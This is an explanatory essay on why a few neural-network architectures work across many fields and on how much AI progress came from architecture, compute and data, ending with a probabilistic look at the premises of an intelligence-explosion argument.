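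The two studies may not contradict each other. Khandelwal and colleagues used pictures with captions, the kind of data that also did harm in Tong's experiments, and their network had no layers reserved for one modality. *More Than Seeing* also points out that changing the share of pictures usually changes the text, and its experiments keep the text fixed while removing the visual content. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes a related flaw in several earlier studies, which added text to a collection of captioned pictures and so changed both the mixture and the total amount of data.

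In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a model trained on text and pictures from the beginning did better on language tests than one that got its first pictures after 60 percent of the training. This supports native training, but it also means developers have to get the timing of the data right. With a shared architecture, they put much of the work that used to go into a separate network for each field into choosing the proportions, order and encoding of the data. That work can take a lot of computation. Khandelwal and colleagues used roughly 300,000 processor-hours to measure how three kinds of data interact in one design.

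## Why one family of networks fits many tasks, and where it fits badly

Convolution, recurrence and attention all worked in fields far from their original ones, and the transformer needed the fewest changes. Researchers have offered several explanations, which lead to different expectations about tasks that nobody has tried yet.

### What a network can represent

The oldest explanation is the universal approximation theorem. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, to any accuracy, if the layer has enough units. The reason is easy to see with a single input. Three rectified linear units can together produce a bump, a function that is zero except near one point, and a row of bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

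"Enough units" can be a very large number, however. Covering the space of 784-pixel images with bumps, at ten brightness levels per pixel, would take 10⁷⁸⁴ bumps. Cleverer constructions need fewer, but the ability to approximate any continuous function doesn't explain why networks work well on images, because polynomials have it too and aren't used to recognize photographs. The theorem also guarantees only that good weights exist, not that training will find them from a reasonable number of examples.

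Real networks learn well, even though worst-case theory can make a flexible learner seem to need an impossible amount of data. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a learner can fit perfectly however they are labeled. Rohlfs gives the example of a spam filter with a VC dimension of 50. There are about a quadrillion ways to sort 50 emails into spam and not spam, and the filter can match any of them, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will sort the next email correctly. For an error of 5 percent, the general bounds in Rohlfs's survey work out to between 1.25 and roughly 39,000 training examples per unit of VC dimension. Rohlfs considers such worst-case guarantees uninformative because real networks do much better. Something about the networks or the data must make learning easier than the worst case.

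### Why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't forbid generality

A theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 shows that every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen examples right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. This seems to rule out general learners.

Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and training reveals six of the labels. The other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Every learner's accuracy on the two unseen inputs, averaged over the four cases, is therefore one half.

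Some people conclude that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the average runs over problems that are nearly all noise. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*. If *x* is a random string of *n* bits, then

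$$P\big(K(x)\le n-k\big)\le 2^{1-k}$$

so at most one string in 524,288 has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Labels of real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables and photographs, and used the networks' predictions to store the labels in compressed form. On most datasets this took far less space than storing the labels directly, even counting the network.

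Networks also seem to be biased toward simple answers. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even before training, when its weights were random, GPT-2 produced simple repeating sequences much more often than complicated ones. In another experiment, Goldblum's group turned tables of data on airline delays and clicks into images, with one column per pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on them. The network generalized well even though these images have no spatial structure, and a mathematical guarantee based only on the network's simplicity accounted for most of its performance.

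If real problems tend to be simple and networks tend towards simple solutions, one learner can do well on many problems, though it may not be the best learner for each. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this by replacing two fixed functions inside a small transformer, the softmax and the non-linearity in the fully connected layers, with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves to one task, froze them, and trained new networks with them on the same task and on others.

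The gains were large on simple algorithmic tasks. For example, networks with fitted curves learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast. But most of the gains disappeared when the task changed, and many of the specialized designs then did worse than a standard transformer. The gains on English text and computer code were small but carried over between datasets much better. The standard transformer is apparently a good compromise for language but a poor fit for arithmetic. Teney and colleagues see this as evidence that no single architecture is optimal for a vast range of tasks, although they tested only small models and leave open whether one design could combine the advantages.

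### The structure that natural data share

Convolutional networks beat fully connected ones on photographs. Both tend toward simple answers, so that tendency alone can't explain the difference. The usual explanation is that many natural signals are hierarchies of parts, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton argued in their 2015 review. Edges form motifs, which form parts of objects, which form whole objects. Sounds likewise form syllables, then words, then sentences. The parts at each level are mostly close together, and the same parts recur in many combinations. If a face had five features and each came in ten shapes, there would be 100,000 possible faces, but a network that learned the features separately would have only 50 shapes to learn. Deep networks with local operations suit such data, whichever sense or instrument it comes from.

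Shuffled pixels show how this differs from simplicity in general. Recording one fixed shuffle of a 28 by 28 image takes about 6,400 bits, or 800 bytes, and anyone with that record can undo the shuffle, so no information is lost. The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, or 47 million bytes of pixels, so shuffling all of them the same way adds almost nothing to the length of their shortest description. Convolution still does badly on the shuffled images, because it relies on how the regularities are arranged and not just on how simple they are. Attention depends much less on the arrangement but needs more examples.

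### Do networks converge on the same picture of the world?

Pictures and text may have more in common than their general form, because both describe the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest that fewer solutions work as a network is trained on more tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and that a bias toward simple solutions narrows the options further.

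To test this, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a vector and a language model did the same with each caption. For each item *i*, they found the *k* = 10 nearest other items according to each model, and counted how many the two lists had in common:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

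On this measure of similarity, unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Better language models had higher scores, up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity obscured by some noise or only weak similarity. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

Later tests narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some measures of similarity rise automatically with the length of the vectors. Researchers also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, they mismatched the pictures and captions at random and measured how much similarity remained. The correction lowered the correlation between similarity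 and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between items.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether models agree even on which items are neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models for the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption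 about the same make for the language model. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models also no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

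Other papers object to the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different modalities align but sees no reason to bring in an underlying Platonic reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that spurious correlations may produce part of the alignment. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on the criterion used to compare them.

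Agreement on broad categories, the result that held up, fits the shared-structure explanation, but Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data would produce it anyway. This agreement gives little reason to expect that a network trained in one field already contains most of what another field requires. The experiments with frozen language models also weaken that expectation, since training all the weights worked better on every task.

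### The comparison with the brain

The brain might use one learning method for every sense. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay, argues for this view and traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has much the same structure throughout. Areas for sight and hearing may therefore run the same learning procedure on different inputs.

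The best-known evidence is a 2000 experiment on ferrets, in which Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerve pathways from the eyes to the auditory cortex. This area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with normal visual cortex. The essay suggests that the crude surgery may explain the poorer vision, but a real difference between the two areas would also explain it. Blind people provide further evidence. Some find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process largely in brain areas normally used for sight. Others have gained a primitive form of vision from a device that presents images as touch on the tongue.

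The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularized the rival view that evolution equipped the mind with many specialized programs, such as those for recognizing faces or avoiding predators. This view is supported by the fact that the areas of the cortex are in nearly the same places and do the same jobs in every member of a species, though inherited wiring that brings the same inputs to the same places could also explain this. The ferret experiments don't settle the question either, because sight and hearing are both senses, so swapping them doesn't show that cortex can learn any kind of task.

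Even on the essay's account, much of the brain is specialized. The cerebellum, the hippocampus and the basal ganglia have different structures and jobs, and infants are born with taste detectors and some initial preferences. So the brain is better evidence for a building block shared among the senses than for one design that does everything.

### Unusual tasks

Researchers developed these networks for vision, speech and language, so success in those fields may exaggerate how general the networks are. In *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) assembled ten tasks, most of them far from these fields. They included a standard image task for comparison and chose only data that convolutional networks can process. They trained a Wide ResNet, an ordinary image network, with its default settings.

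*Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same tasks to test transformers already trained on text or photographs. Plain fine-tuning continues training on the new task. The paper's own method, RECRAFT, first trains an input stage that makes the new data resemble the data the transformer was trained on, while keeping apart examples that need different answers. The numbers below are errors, so lower is better.

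| Task | Measure | Wide ResNet | Expert design | Transformer, plain fine-tuning | Transformer, RECRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | % wrong | 23.4 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Photographs projected onto a sphere | % wrong | 85.8 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 26.4 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | % wrong | 6.8 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Land cover from satellite data | % wrong | 15.5 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
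| Sound events | 1 − mAP | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Heart disease from ECGs | 1 − F1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Function of DNA sequences | 1 − AUC | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Cosmic rays in telescope images | 1 − AUC | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Fluid flow | relative error | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.0074 | 0.0072 |
| Distances within proteins | mean error | 3.84 | 3.37 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

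The image network did worse than the expert design on eight of the ten tasks, and its error on fluid flow was nine times as large. Perceiver IO, the transformer built for any kind of input, did even worse on most tasks when trained from scratch. It misclassified 70 percent of the small photographs and 22 percent of the hand gestures. Several of these datasets have only a few thousand examples, too few for a network with such weak built-in assumptions about its input.

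Tu and colleagues also trained 15,625 small architectures on the muscle signals and on fluid flow. Architectures that ranked high on one set of photographs ranked high on others, but their ranking on photographs was unrelated to their ranking on these two tasks. In Google's experiment on soundtracks, by contrast, better image networks were also better at sound. But spectrograms resemble pictures, and Google had millions of hours of sound. An improvement to an architecture may carry over to new data only when there is enough of it or it is similar enough to the old data.

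By 2026 the results were more favourable to the general family. Pretrained transformers adapted with RECRAFT beat the expert designs on all ten tasks. Plain fine-tuning did worse than the expert designs on four of them, so part of the success depends on careful adaptation. The comparison with the expert designs somewhat favours the transformers, because those designs date from 2021 or earlier and the transformer for image-like tasks had already been trained on many photographs. On a separate set of eight physics simulations, RECRAFT beat specialized methods on only four.

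### Tables

Tables of mixed data, such as hospital or bank records, were the longest-lasting exception. For years, gradient-boosted decision trees were the best method for them. Each tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether a patient is over 60, and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) describes an experiment much like shuffling pixels. It replaced the columns with random mixtures of all the columns, a rotation that loses no information, and the neural networks then outperformed the trees. In a real table, each column means something by itself. Trees use this, while a fully connected network starts by mixing the columns anyway. Many columns are also irrelevant. As *TabPFN* (2022) explains, Andrew Ng proved that for any learner unaffected by rotation, the worst-case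 number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

TabPFN was an early version of the approach that later overtook the trees. It is a transformer trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. Its successors now lead TabArena, a public comparison on 51 datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports better predictions than tuned trees and much faster training.

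*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much special design such a model involves. The network applies attention within columns, then across each row, and repeats both steps before it compresses each row into a single vector. The developers also built their assumptions about tables into the training data. They generated artificial tables from random networks of cause and effect and discarded those in which nothing could be learned. TabAbax ranked 11th of 99 entries on TabArena. Its rating was 1,676, compared with 1,000 for an untuned random forest, an older tree method. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means beating the random forest on about 98 percent of datasets. Better artificial tables added 228 points on tasks that predict a number, with no change to the architecture.

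Cheng and colleagues call tree methods highly competitive, and *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses CatBoost, a popular one, as a strong baseline because it works well without tuning. The same paper estimates that two leading table transformers were trained on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion rows. Some of the transformers' advantage also comes from averaging several predictions for each table, according to *FTFM* (2026).

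### Which explanations extend to research

Research gives slower feedback and fewer examples than vision, speech or language tasks. Universal approximation also applies to research, but explains equally little there. The shared-structure explanation covers part of research, because transformers already handle data such as papers, code and measurements. But past findings may not contain enough regularity to predict which new idea will succeed.

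Goldblum and colleagues make a more direct case for automation. Choosing an architecture is itself a research decision, and they calculate that a computer could pick the best of 100 million candidates using only 20,000 test examples. With 99 percent probability, the chosen architecture's accuracy on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. They admit that training so many candidates is impractical. The margin also widens with fewer examples, in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. If each example were the outcome of a research project and only 100 were available, the margin would be 14 times as wide, or 48 points, which is too wide to be useful.

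Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that must do well on many tasks. They say that robotics has not converged, partly because slow and expensive hardware keeps data scarce. Experiments in many sciences have the same problem.

The unusual tasks and the tables are more encouraging, since pretraining made a few thousand examples enough, and artificial practice problems replaced real ones. But all those examples had clear answers. Developers can produce similar numbers of practice problems for research when a computer can check the result quickly, as with a proof, a program that must pass tests or a change that should lower a small model's loss. There are few past examples of whether a change that helps a small model still helps one a thousand times larger, and each new example requires a full training run.

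## How much a change of architecture contributes to progress

Language modelling has the best record of how the benefit of an improvement changes as networks grow. Several groups have used it to estimate how much of the progress since 2012 came from better designs, from more compute and from better data. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things as an algorithm.

### Converting a better design into compute

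A new architecture might lower a model's loss by a few percent, but that number alone doesn't show whether the change is important. The compute-equivalent gain expresses the improvement as a reduction in compute. If the old design reaches some loss with compute *C*, and the new design reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. A gain of 2 means the new design needs half the compute.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a design that lowers the loss slightly can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of compute. If the exponent is −0.10, doubling the compute removes just under 7 percent of that part. A new design that lowers that part by 7 percent at every scale therefore matches the old design run with about twice the compute.

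If the two designs have different powers, the gain changes with scale. Suppose, with exponents invented for this example, that the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.08 under the old design and −0.10 under the new one. The two designs reach the same loss when

$$a\,C^{-0.08} = b\,\Big(\frac{C}{f}\Big)^{-0.10}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. Raising both sides to the power −10 and solving for *f* gives

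$$f = \Big(\frac{a}{b}\Big)^{10} C^{\,0.2}$$

The exponent 0.2 is 1 − 0.08/0.10. A millionfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10⁶ to the power 0.2, or about 16. If the designs tie at 10¹⁶ operations, the new one needs 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations to match the old one at 10²². Below 10¹⁶ the new design is worse, so a researcher who tested it only there would discard it.

In this formula, *C* is the old design's compute. If *C* is instead the new design's compute, the exponent is 0.25, and a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 32. A published gain therefore means little without the scale and the design used for comparison. A gain is called scale-dependent if it grows with compute and scale-invariant if it stays the same.

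### A 22,000-fold saving

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast such savings accumulated. They collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's date, number of weights and amount of training text. They then fitted a formula in which a later model behaves as if it were larger than it is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\,g\,(Y-Y_0)}$$

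Here *N* is the actual number of weights, *Y* is the year, *Y*₀ is a reference year and *g* is the rate of progress. A matching formula covers the amount of text. According to the fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting total reduction as 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

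That total is very uncertain, because an error in the rate compounds over time. The 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over eleven years would give savings of roughly 90 million-fold and 700-fold respectively. Even a steady halving time of eight months would give about 90,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than algorithms did, despite the arrival of the transformer.

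The formula assumes that the methods of a given year save the same factor at every size. Ho's group tried versions in which the scaling exponents varied, and some predicted held-out results nearly as well, so published scores alone couldn't show whether the assumption holds. The formula also has no separate term for the quality of the training text, so if a model did better because its developers had cleaned their data, the fit attributed the gain to algorithmic progress.

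Ho and colleagues cite a similar trend in vision, where Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network at its original size. Modernizing its loss function, training procedure and protection against memorization reduced the error rate by 60 percent. A good part of the progress that people credit to better networks may come from better ways of training them.

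### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach's group, based mainly at MIT, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They varied one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components were the non-linear function, the position vectors, the normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule that uses slopes to change the weights).

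Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, and the newer non-linear functions and position vectors helped a little. Normalization and the optimizer helped more, but still less than twofold.

The gains also didn't multiply when the changes were combined. The product of the individual gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, was 21.7, but the group measured a total gain of only 7.9. Several changes may correct the same weakness, and correcting it a second time doesn't help. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

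Some improvements were too hard to test in this setup, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. These were a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, at most 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into fragments. Even with these included, the total at small scale was about 76, or 1/290 of 22,000.

Earlier surveys of design changes had also found little improvement. Greff and colleagues tested eight variants of the LSTM, including versions with individual gates removed, and none was significantly better than the standard design. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested many published modifications to the transformer in one shared setup that covered most common uses in language processing. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did help were mostly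 minor changes or came from people who had worked in the codebase used for the tests.

Narang and colleagues suspect that many reported improvements depend on details of the implementation. Rothermel's experiments with frozen language models support this, because the learning rate alone decided which network looked best. This is awkward for the idea of easy self-improvement. Researchers had proposed dozens of small changes to a very general design, with evidence for each, but most didn't help in somebody else's code, let alone in another modality.

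### The switch that grew with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained three families of networks: modern transformers, "retro" transformers with older versions of four components, and LSTMs. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The group tuned the learning rate for each family.

The two transformers' losses fell at almost the same rate as compute increased, so the improvements made since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Ho's group had estimated a 60-fold gain from the same change of architecture.

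Gundlach and colleagues calculated the total gain since the LSTM by combining the gains from individual changes, assuming a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations for 2023. Because gains multiply, they divided up the logarithm of the total, so two tenfold gains would each account for half of a hundredfold gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
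| New balance between weights and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row reflects a change in how developers divide compute between network size and text, not a change of architecture. In 2020, an influential paper by Jared Kaplan and others recommended that developers put most of their additional compute into larger networks and less into additional text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, finding that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 error did little harm at the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, but more as compute budgets grew. The estimate of 3.7 assumes that developers followed the first recommendation and then the second, which is unclear for many models.

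The rebuilt total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference could come from better data, better handling of text fragments, many small untested improvements, or an error in the exponents.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest point of this reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. Training a network of 29 million weights on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the fitted lines roughly five powers of ten beyond the experiments. At that distance, a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the result. In the invented example, changing the new design's exponent from −0.10 to −0.09 would reduce the effect of a millionfold rise in compute from 16 to less than 5. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between their exponents by a quarter in each direction, the exact multipliers changed, but the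 switch to transformers and the new balance of weights and data still accounted for most of the total.

The comparison may also have used a weak LSTM. It had a single layer, while the LSTMs that Sutskever's group used for translation in 2014 had four. Gundlach and colleagues defend the choice by noting that one layer did better than two at both the smallest and the largest size they tried. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have made the same effort for LSTMs. Gundlach's group admits that better settings might narrow the gap or even change how it grows. Similarly, the older optimizer SGD long seemed unsuitable for transformers, until a study with the right settings got close to the usual results.

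Other studies disagree on how much architecture affects the rate at which models improve with scale. Gundlach and colleagues mention several that found nearly the same scaling exponents across architectures and optimizers. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in modelling speech sounds, so the effect isn't confined to text. For photographs, Smith's group found that an older convolutional design performed about as well as vision transformers when trained with a similar amount of compute. The switch to attention may have been equivalent to a increase in compute of hundreds of times in language but very little in image classification, even though both now use the same design.

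Another problem is that measured algorithmic progress can rise when only compute grows. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which in the invented example would raise the gain over the old design by 42 percent a year without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a real case, in which compute grows while the design stays fixed as a transformer with mixtures of experts. Its gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while its gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2. A steep curve of algorithmic progress can therefore result from one good idea from 2017 and a growing budget. This also matters for AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, because gains that come from growing budgets would then be smaller.

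### The case for data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) give a different explanation of recent progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They then used the recipes to train models on the collections, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would not be a fair comparison between models trained on different text.

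At the largest budget, changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text contributed a factor of 12.0, and changing from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe contributed a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text drew on a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to recognize text that improves a model.

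Once again the gains don't multiply. Patel and Han report that moving from the old recipe and data to the new ones saved a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, but they are referring to test scores, where the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation.

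The choice of tests probably favours the data side. The Pile, a newer collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older Reddit-based one. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which consist of questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text and need far more of it. Most of the collections are selections from the same public copy of the web, so this source of progress has a limit unless developers can generate useful text artificially.

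Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Large training runs can fail in ways that small ones don't, such as when gradients explode or memory runs out, and many design changes made large runs possible. A normalization step that prevents a collapse at 10²⁵ operations may save no compute at 10¹⁹, so measuring savings at small scale would miss its benefit. The same objection applies to the small ablations by Gundlach's group, who acknowledge that some of the changes they tested mainly make training more reliable.

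Patel and Han's result is compatible with the 72 percent that Gundlach's group attributes to the transformer. The oldest recipe Patel and Han compare is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the most important change of architecture. Both studies find that later changes to the model helped only as much as a few times more compute would have, at the scales they could test. A year earlier, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued that data was important, but it noted that large developers were again adopting bigger changes of architecture, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's new form of attention.

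### The case for algorithms

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, seems to hold the opposite view. In December 2026 he published the loss of the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports him as saying that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it has been the main source of growth in capabilities (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

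Kaplan compares algorithms with the compute of a training run. This comparison has no separate place for data, so an improvement that Patel and Han would credit to better text can count as algorithmic here. The same goes for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and successful attempts shape its weights. That stage explains much of the recent progress:

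| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The gains described here in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not require a new family of networks. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only comparisons within one company make sense. Three Claude models predicted text equally well but differed by more than ten points. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and above GPT-4.5, which predicted text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's figures, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity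 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), attributes nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to reasoning and to training after pretraining.

Pretraining progress sped up in 2026. Claude's loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026. It was 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased internal model in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Most Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so bigger training runs are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's improvement. Either a better architecture or better data could have produced this decline, and a curve of loss against time can't distinguish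 between them.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. In his comparison, the final training run doesn't include the compute used to find an improvement, so a company can spend heavily on compute and still record the result as algorithmic progress.

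### What each estimate counts

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions, as a comparison of annual rates shows:

| Estimate | Years | Gain per year | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | everything in pretraining except the number of weights and the amount of text |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | architecture, training method, mixtures of experts, balance of weights and data |
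| Patel and Han, models | 2019–2025 | 1.24 | architecture and training method |
| Patel and Han, data | 2019–2025 | 1.51 | choice and filtering of public text |

The range is even wider when training after the pretraining stage is also counted. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025, measured by how quickly the compute needed to catch up with an earlier level of ability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, with halving times between six and eight months, agree only by coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model and one the cost of running it, so their agreement doesn't confirm any of them.

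Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, because it could consist mostly of better data and a few scale-dependent changes. It also warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. The annual rates are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether architecture, data or training method has contributed most since 2023.

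The evidence on individual changes is firmer. In Gundlach's reconstruction, only two small changes stand out as having large effects. Replacing recurrence with attention took little code, and correcting the balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text took none. Most of the estimated benefit of both came from the larger compute budgets that followed. At the scale of a small experiment, a modern transformer, with everything researchers had added since 2017, needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. Ordinary adjustments to the architecture usually reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and many published ones gave no benefit in another group's code. Researchers looking for another change as valuable as attention would have to distinguish it from many such adjustments, possibly at a scale where it doesn't yet perform any better than they do.

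## The argument from general architectures to an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion see the switch from recurrence to attention as an example of the kind of change AI might discover once it works on its own design. But getting from such a discovery to an explosion takes several more steps, and the evidence about general architectures supports some of them much better than others.

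### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A system that can learn many different tasks can have a simple design.
2. A small change to such a design can improve it in many fields at once, or open up new ones.
3. AI research is one of the tasks that such a system can learn.
4. An AI system that does AI research will find further improvements.
5. These improvements raise its research ability faster than the next ones become harder to find.

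If all five are true, AI progress keeps accelerating, at least until it meets some physical limit.

The spread of convolution, recurrence and attention is direct evidence for the first premise and mixed evidence for the second. Newer image networks were also better at recognizing sounds, but an architecture's ranking on photographs did not predict its ranking on muscle signals or fluid flow. The third premise extends the pattern from tasks with many examples and clear answers to a task that often has neither. Generality gives the last two premises almost no support, because human researchers found nearly all the improvements described so far. The evidence on whether AI can find them too is its record in research, and whether the loop then speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

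Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives the first two premises a probability of 0.5 each, the third and fourth 0.8 each, and the last 0.2, in each case assuming that the earlier premises are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.032. If this person becomes certain of the first two, it rises fourfold, to 0.128. Evidence of generality can therefore make an explosion much more likely and still leave it unlikely.

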